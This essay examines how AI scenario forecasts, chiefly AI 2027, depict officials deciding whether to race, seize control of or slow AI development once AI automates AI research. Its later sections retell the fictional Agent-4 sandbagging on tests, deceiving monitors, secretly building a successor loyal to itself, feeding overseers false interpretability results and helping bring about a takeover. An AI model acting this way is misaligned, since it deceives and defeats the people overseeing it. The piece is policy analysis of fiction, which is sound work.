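# How AI scenario forecasts model the government decision point during an intelligence explosion

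## What scenario forecasts are and which decision they describe

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Forecasters write these stories either to let readers check them against later events or to try out a policy on an imagined future. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company uses its own AI systems to speed up its research until the White House must decide whether to intervene. Other groups have since written stories, essays and games with a similar premise.

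Most AI scenario forecasts center on a decision point, the moment when officials learn that AI systems now do most of the work of building better AI systems. The officials must then choose whether to let the work continue, take control of it, or slow it down.

### Automated AI research and the intelligence explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing, coding and testing new AI systems. It differs from the automation of other work, such as accounting, because a better model is also better at research, so it helps to make the next one. If each round speeds up the one after it, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Scenario writers usually extend the process to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

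Kokotajlo and colleagues track the speed of this loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. Algorithmic research is the search for better ways of turning computing power into capable models. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes about ten months of algorithmic progress in one month.

Computing power keeps growing at its ordinary pace, since better AI software does not make it possible to build chip factories ten times faster. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of current AI progress. On that split, a month at a multiplier of 10 brings ten months of algorithmic progress but only one month of growth in computing power, which together equal about five and a half months of ordinary overall progress.

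The multiplier also describes speed relative to human research, and progress at that speed can reach a limit. Suppose human researchers had been halving the cost of training a given model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days until the easy improvements ran out. If human researchers would have reached that point after five to ten years, the accelerated research would reach it after roughly 18 to 37 days. A very high multiplier may therefore produce a few weeks of extraordinary progress followed by a plateau.

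In late 2026, AI research is only partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

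The most direct estimate of how this affects the overall pace concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at roughly twice its historical rate. People easily confuse that figure with the speed-ups in algorithmic progress and in researchers' labour, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the three relate. Overall progress combines algorithms and computing power, so if AI doubles the total through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Researchers' labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed-up in labour has to be the square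 of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in the starting figure, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up by four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. "Twice as fast", "three times as fast" and "ten times as fast" can therefore all describe the same company in the same month, so an official who hears one of these figures needs to know whether it refers to overall progress, algorithmic progress or labour.

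Forecasters also disagree on where automation begins. In *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets the threshold at AI that can speed up the whole research process threefold, even if nobody has used it to do so. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its later and stricter milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, tests whether progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. A company could pass this test while its people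 still choose every research direction. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), humans there still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Stories, essays and games

In a narrative scenario, the authors choose the outcome, including what the president hears and then does. Readers can only judge whether the sequence seems plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, asking what would come next, then threw the draft away and did it again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They reached the race ending first, then added a slowdown branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

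The Centre for Future Generations used a more mechanical method. Its team picked nine yes-or-no conditions, including automated AI research, a narrow American lead over China and a binding international safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. Deciding which combinations to discard still required judgment. For example, the team rejected an escalating contest between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority without the gains such research brings. That may well be right, but it means the scenarios assume a link between automated research and great-power rivalry, so readers cannot treat that link as a finding.

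An essay argues for what governments will do or should do. It doesn't need a plot, so it doesn't have to say which official was in the room. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, comments on METR's assessment of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop described above.) He advises Congress to subpoena the company for the full version. A reader can weigh the reasons for that advice without believing that Congress will follow it.

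In a tabletop exercise, also called a wargame, people play officials, companies or states and take turns deciding how to respond to events. The organisers set the opening situation and usually decide the result of each move, but they do not script the president's response. The different forms of forecast also draw on one another. *AI 2027*, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. None of these forms involves observing a real government. A story is mainly evidence of what its writers find believable, and a game is mainly evidence of what one group of players did.

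A work in any of the three forms can be a forecast or a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aim for predictive accuracy and recommend nothing, although one of their endings is plainly better than the other. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive" and offers them to help policymakers prepare for critical decisions. It would be a mistake to fault the Centre's scenarios for a date that slips, or to read Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending as advice.

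A forecast's errors can be measured. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario after its first year and found quantitative progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true because they measure different things, but both concern the technology. Nobody has yet been able to check the scenario's big government decisions, because they fall in 2027.

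### The choice and six questions about it

The three options at the decision point overlap. Racing means continuing at or near full speed to keep or gain a lead, and a government can race simply by doing nothing while companies compete. It can also take control, for instance by merging companies or placing their laboratories under military security, and then either race harder than the companies did or stop. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development, and a pause is a slowdown to zero at the frontier. A country can do either on its own or as part of a deal, and a deal needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is keeping it.

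A government that ordered a pause on one dangerous model might barely reduce the total computing power going to experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The company reported that the following week, the computing power going to experiments on models of that class fell by 59%, but increased use by other classes of model made up about 85% of the drop.

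The option officials prefer will depend heavily on the lead, which is how many months the front-running project is ahead of its nearest rival. A slowdown uses up the lead. In *AI 2027*, the imagined company starts out three to nine months ahead of its competitors. A six-month lead normally represents six months of algorithmic progress, but if the front-runner has been making progress at 10 times the normal rate throughout, it represents as much as five years of normal progress. This gives officials a reason to think they have time to wait, and an equally good reason to fear what happens if the rival gets ahead.

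Six questions make it possible to compare one fictional government with another:

1. Who learns that AI research has become automated? It could be a president and two advisers, or a legislature, or allied governments and the public.
2. Through which channel does the news reach them? A briefing by the company carries the company's interests with it in a way that a government test, a whistleblower or an intelligence report does not.
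3. What evidence do they have? They may see measurements of research speed, or signs of misalignment (an AI system having goals other than those its developers meant to give it), or only someone's word.
4. What options do they see? A deal that nobody in the room knows how to verify may never come up.
5. How large do they think their lead is? Their belief drives the choice, even when it is wrong. The theft of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, can wipe out a lead without the owner noticing.
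6. Who decides? The formal authority may lie with a president while the practical power lies with a chief executive, or with whoever controls the data centres.

The answers can change during a single story, often because the author or game organiser adds a trigger event that forces the decision or changes its result.

### Why the decision is hard

Officials depend on the companies for nearly everything they would want to know. The most capable systems are internal, so a ministry that tests only the products on sale would miss an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

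Access to a company's information helps outside evaluators less than one might hope. Anthropic gave METR internal metrics, forecasts and interviews with staff, far more than most outsiders get, but kept the right to redact. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the company said it could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but it means the public sees METR's conclusion with only part of the evidence for it. A government with legal powers could demand the rest, but it would first have to know that the evidence existed. In September, OpenAI itself called for companies to be legally required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

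Even people who have seen the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has met its thresholds. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's public report with the company's policy and thought the company had already met that threshold.

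An adviser could also give a president quite different evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, *AI 2027* implies lengths more than a hundred times those the two companies recorded. Cotra's and Naam's essays appeared about two weeks apart and do not flatly contradict each other, since an AI that fails at long, messy assignments can still speed up a laboratory by doing thousands of short ones. But only Cotra's would alarm an official, and evidence confirming either may arrive too late to be useful.

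Time is the other difficulty. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the tasks AI systems can handle will become ten times as long during a year-long official inquiry. Governments often need longer. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal to law. At a multiplier of 10, that period would bring over thirty years' worth of algorithmic progress, unless researchers ran out of ideas first. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within a year, though they think the real process could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

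Forecasts can change faster than a committee's schedule allows for. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the *AI 2027* team, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues wrote that by 10 November they all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and that METR's report on a single company was the main reason they had changed their minds.

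## AI 2027: how the fictional White House learns what is happening

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and a scenario he wrote in 2021 had correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland had a background in competitive forecasting and Thomas Larsen in AI safety research and policy, while Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story.

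The team's median forecasts were somewhat later than 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the original date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The fictional officials therefore get less time at each step than the team thought real ones probably would. By November 2026, however, the team had come to expect the key milestone in 2027.

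The leading American company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, both invented to avoid singling out a real firm. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese leadership starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a heavily guarded data centre complex at a nuclear power plant. When Lifland and colleagues checked this part against events in August 2026, they thought the six-month gap was about right but had seen no sign of the merger. In the story, this centralisation later protects DeepCent from American sabotage.

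OpenBrain numbers its models, and the government's understanding usually trails the newest one.

| Model | When it appears | What it can do | Speed-up of algorithmic research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Well-specified coding tasks | 1.5x, later 2x |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3x |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4x, rising to 10x in June and 25x in August |
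| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | 50x |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends. The later ones are much more speculative and draw on the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the story. For each step up in capability, *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need working only on software, then shortens that time to allow for help from AI.

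### February 2027: a briefing and a theft

In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team has no evidence that the model would try. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, and uses the model for AI research instead.

In *AI 2027*, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do: 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the staff, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers intend). Fifteen of the officials are in the White House, ten each are in the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and five are in the US AI Safety Institute. None of the officials are from Congress, the courts or the State Department. China also has several spies inside the project.

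In AI 2027, the government first learns of automated research in February, when OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. No law in the story requires the company to do this, but it reasons that the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop it and might be displeased to find out some other way. AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. A friendly White House can also do the company favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws or even slowing down its competitors.

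The officials care most about cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which the Department of Defense sees as a critical advantage. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever the current crisis is. Because officials in effect treat the model as a weapon, they are more likely to ask how to protect it than how it is affecting the pace of research.

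Someone raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call it premature. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He puts off any major action and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

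China steals Agent-2's weights before the new requirements can help. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because 40% of China's AI computing power is already in the guarded complex, which has no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

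The theft does not slow OpenBrain. The simplest robust protection would be to close every high-bandwidth connection to its data centres, but the data centres that train the models have to exchange weights quickly, and cutting those links would delay progress too much. OpenBrain keeps them open and adds monitoring and a layer of encryption. In the story, the theft mainly heightens the sense that the country is in an arms race, though it could have been an argument for stopping until the next model was safe from thieves.

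For the theft, AI 2027 assumes that by 2026 the leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders, but not a determined state. In their August review, Lifland and colleagues doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached even that level, since neither was secure against current AI agents, though they said the weights might be better protected. In November, the same team warned that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights too. Both assessments come from the team that wrote the scenario, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

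### March to July 2027: briefings at home, silence abroad

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. They agree that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, is probably imminent, but they disagree about what it will lead to. If AI is near human level and improving quickly, superintelligence should follow soon. Most officials and experts still underestimate the pace, partly because few people have access to OpenBrain's newest systems and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3, so there has been no wave of job losses to make officials confront the question.

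So the officials keep improving security. The contract now requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some non-Americans and people with suspect political views are fired or sidelined. So are some who sympathise with AI safety, because the government or the company fears they would become whistleblowers. Losing these people does OpenBrain little harm because most of the work is automated, but it may hurt the government more, since they are the most likely to tell an official that something is wrong. The clearances also fail to catch the last spy, who keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

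America's allies know almost nothing. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the promise doesn't cover a model that only OpenBrain uses, however powerful it is. The European Union knows equally little, because the company has not offered its best models there.

In June the multiplier reaches 10. The best human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, most of it made by AI. According to *AI 2027*, removing these researchers would still halve the speed of research. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors, seeing that they are falling behind, lobby for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because the President already supports OpenBrain.

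OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. Outside evaluators get the model only a week before release. After one of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making them. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. Sales still go ahead, with the weights kept on OpenBrain's servers and safeguards that withstand users' attempts to bypass them. The public now has some idea of what OpenBrain can build, and 60% disapprove of the company while 25% approve.

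### August 2027: the White House grasps the explosion

In AI 2027, the White House does not grasp the intelligence explosion until August, six months after its first briefing. By then AI is making research 25 times faster, and officials can no longer dismiss it as the equivalent of giving researchers good assistants, as they could when the speedup was two or three times.

Real officials may already be seeing a speed-up small enough to dismiss. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms make up half of progress, as the scenario assumes, algorithmic research would have to be running about 2.4 times as fast to produce that total, which is within the range the fictional White House ignores. Ignoring a speed-up that stayed twofold would be understandable, but in the scenario the multiplier rises from 3 to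 25 in seven months, so an official who waits for an undeniable figure loses most of the time available to make decisions.

By August the mood among the informed officials is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. They wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave a country defenceless. The President, who has been betrayed by flatterers before, asks whether the AIs might be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. The AI Safety Institute has five people cleared for the project, but they give no second opinion in the scene.

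In the White House's view, stopping would mean a catastrophic defeat by China. The numbers in the story make that fear look overdone, at least for the moment:

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | 70%, including OpenBrain's 20% | 10%, almost all of it working for DeepCent |
| Research multiplier at the leading company | 25 | 10 |
| Position | Two months ahead | Two months behind, moving at about half OpenBrain's pace |

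The administration offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the race. It tightens export controls on chips and orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. It also wiretaps the company's employees and finally catches the last spy. The administration gives Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, because it may need their goodwill in a conflict.

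Officials also draw up four contingency plans. Under the first, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 acknowledges that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might buy them off. The second plan, a last resort, is military strikes on Chinese data centres.

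A much smaller group works on what to do if an AI goes rogue. Its members think this unlikely. They fear that such an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, more than what it could do alone. AI 2027 compares this with Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and came back with an army recruited mainly from the Aztecs' local enemies. Nobody is sure how to plan against that, so the officials and OpenBrain settle for an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious turns up.

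The last plan is an arms-control treaty. Diplomats ask whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue, and how each could check that the other had stopped. It would help that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a precedent. But the administration prefers to widen its lead. China has more reason to want a deal because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

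The list does not include a unilateral slowdown. The seizure and the strikes are meant for a threat to America's lead, and the treaty would require evidence of a rogue AI. Within weeks, OpenBrain's own researchers have some evidence of that kind.

### September 2027: the evidence stays inside the company

OpenBrain now runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The narrator tells the reader outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could tell honest answers from merely convincing ones only where someone could check. The people in the story have less to go on, and *AI 2027* sets out their evidence in some detail:

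- Agent-3, which is in charge of testing Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks with random noise added, and the human alignment researchers learn of this afterwards. Noise ought to make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been quietly holding back.
- Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, keep signalling that Agent-4 is processing ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with them.
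- The safety team has deliberately built misaligned models to study. They stay misaligned through further training, and the company's methods cannot reliably detect it.

Each piece of evidence has a possible innocent explanation. The probes give false alarms, and so do tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain would probably miss a misaligned model, not that it has one. Sceptics inside the company add that Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in secure data centres. That argument is flawed because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity.

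The ambiguity also depends on a guess that models from Agent-3 onwards will reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still thought mostly in plain English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more hopeful. It also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4.

The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario does not show anyone passing the memo to the government.

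### October 2027: the leak and the Oversight Committee

A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." The article also reports that Agent-4 could help make biological weapons, is highly persuasive and could automate most white-collar jobs. Officials in Washington learn of the evidence of misalignment from this front-page story, eight months after OpenBrain's first briefing.

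The backlash is huge, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify it. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress, which had no part in any earlier decision, subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition, call stopping AI their top priority, though some of them are worried about job losses rather than misalignment. Allied governments realise that Washington had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

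The White House is nervous even before the leak because the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised it. It also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and may not share the country's aims. Because of these concerns, the evidence on Agent-4, and public anger over jobs, it tightens control by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests by employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight, although the executives who declined to shelve Agent-4 in September still help make decisions.

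The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project depends on it, so continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. Washington could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to the people in the room. A treaty seems unlikely partly because the administration showed no interest when China raised the idea in August.

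Outside the scenario, Vice President JD Vance has reasoned similarly. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, he said he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

The story's own figures weaken the argument that pausing would give China the lead. If DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moves at about half its pace, it would need roughly four months to reach the point where OpenBrain stopped, or perhaps less, because better models would speed it up along the way. A pause of several weeks to test Agent-4 would therefore probably not give China the lead, but nobody at the meeting proposes one that short.

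The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise: Agent-4 would get additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and OpenBrain would continue at almost full speed. The offer is attractive to a divided committee because it responds to the memo's concerns without giving up the lead. But the safety team's experiments had already suggested that a misaligned model could go through such training unchanged without anyone being able to tell.

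## AI 2027: the vote to race, the vote to slow down, and a 2026 rewrite

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to slow down. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other, so two members' votes separate the outcomes. Everything before the vote is identical, including the leaked memo, the ambiguous test results, the chief executive's compromise and DeepCent's position two months behind.

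The slowdown majority acts out of fear of misalignment and under immense public pressure. Neither factor explains why the votes differ, because the race majority has heard the same warnings and faces the same protests. AI 2027 also never identifies who voted which way, so readers cannot tell whether officials or executives decided the outcome.

### The vote to race

After voting to race, the committee lets OpenBrain announce extra safety measures. The company modifies the Spec, the document of goals and rules it trains its models to follow, and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders readily conclude that they have dealt with the risk. Agent-4 is as misaligned as before, but more cautious. The safety team keeps sending urgent memos, on top of many earlier ones.

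Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. It secretly designs the new model to protect and extend Agent-4's power, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side.

From then on, Agent-5 controls all the evidence the committee sees. It has access to the company's internal messages and can predict what evidence would make the members slow down, so it keeps that evidence from appearing. It also reassures them, for instance by building a tool for reading a model's thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that the thoughts of the model in question are harmless. An official who had asked for clearer evidence in October would now get clear but false evidence.

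By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own case that AI is misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans support negotiating, but the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

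In October, the argument against stopping was that a two-month lead was too small to risk. A month later the lead is larger, and the argument is that the winning side has no reason to stop. These officials treat both a small lead and a large one as reasons to continue, so it is hard to think of a lead that would have persuaded them to pause. The argument comes from the company that profits from continuing, which has also supplied most of the President's information since February.

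The race ending then runs for another two and a half years. By December, cabinet members, generals and powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day, and AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. In 2028 each side's AI persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the United States and China sign a treaty to replace both AIs with a single one, Consensus-1, but by then US officials can no longer tell what they are signing. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

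### The vote to slow down

Agent-4 keeps running at first after the slowdown vote, because the faction that wants to press on is still strong. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. The copies must now write to one another in English on Slack, where weaker AIs can read everything. They can no longer coordinate easily, and many have to invent new lies to support old ones. The alignment team uses these lies to train a new lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

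OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise in the field by five. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each copy the same questions about its past research. Every copy claims the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the researchers know the subject well and keep asking for details, and the copies contradict one another.

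Using the new lie detector, the team works out what Agent-4 was hiding. Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of understanding a neural network's internal workings, and it planned to use the discovery to pass its own goals on to its successor. In response, OpenBrain's leaders shut it down and bring back older models such as Agent-3.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 on the same circumstantial evidence that did not persuade it in the race ending. Proof emerges only afterwards, because isolated copies of the model cannot agree on a story. A government that demanded proof before it restricted a model like Agent-4 might therefore never get any. This favours responding to weak evidence with small, reversible restrictions, which are less disruptive than a full shutdown and make further evidence easier to find.

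Max Harms doubts that leaders would get even that far. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he argues that how seriously people take misalignment depends heavily on what they already believe. He thinks presidents, who are used to managing people, would probably conclude that the AI needed better oversight, when the remedy might be to build a fundamentally different kind of mind. The chief executive's compromise, which adds training and monitoring, appeals to that instinct. Harms does not hold the point firmly, and he allows that engineers close to a president might argue otherwise.

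Public anger helped stop Agent-4, but it is an equally uncertain guide to what the committee should do next. After the vote, the President and the chief executive announce that they take safety very seriously, but this does not reassure the public. Some people want AI shut down completely, others want to go faster, and others blame the government for the problem. Congress eventually passes payments for workers who have lost their jobs.

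OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned because its training is largely the same, but any serious plotting would show up in its written thoughts. Even under this more careful committee, OpenBrain uses the suspect system, Agent-4, to help train its replacement. OpenBrain reasons that unassisted humans could not keep up and that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

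### What the slowdown costs

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. It spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, while DeepCent keeps developing its own.

| Month | OpenBrain's main research model | Research multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world AI computing power | Position against DeepCent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | 20% | Two months ahead |
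| November 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 at first | Rises to 50% | Lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1, still improving | Rising from 20 | 50% | Level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About the same as October's Agent-4 | 50% | Close |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 50% | Ahead, with DeepCent at 150 |

A month of research produces almost six years of human-pace algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 70, and a year and eight months at a multiplier of 20. Each month with Safer-1 at its initial speed therefore gives up a little over four years of human-pace progress. The actual loss may be smaller, because OpenBrain was already approaching the limits of what it could do with Agent-4's design.

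OpenBrain needs about three months, until January, to regain the capability it had at the vote, but its lead over DeepCent was only two months. DeepCent can catch up by December without matching October's Agent-4, because OpenBrain's own capability has fallen. A freeze that left OpenBrain's best model intact but idle would have reduced the lead more slowly than abandoning the model and rebuilding on a safer design.

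The President tries to make up the difference with other companies' chips. He negotiates with the five trailing American AI companies, whose leaders want to keep their power and have little faith in OpenBrain's safety record. They agree not to sue and to accept token payments in return for places in the merged project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Sharing power with the chief executives avoids the legal fight that made this plan look difficult in August.

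*AI 2027* may make this merger look too easy. *AI 2027 Response* objects that the story overlooks how many large American companies would still be serious competitors, with enough political influence to complicate nationalization. Harms, in the essay for MIRI, likewise expects the leading laboratories to stay very close together as researchers change jobs and ideas leak. If so, the President would face several companies, each with a plausible claim to lead the merged project.

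The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, or from twice China's share to five times. At first, research is still slower than with Agent-4. Even if research speed rose in proportion to computing power, which is a generous assumption, Safer-1's 20 would rise only to 50, short of Agent-4's 70. The extra chips matter more by December, when AIs do all the AI research in both countries and brilliant researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, helped by cyberattacks that slow DeepCent by 25% in December and 40% two months later.

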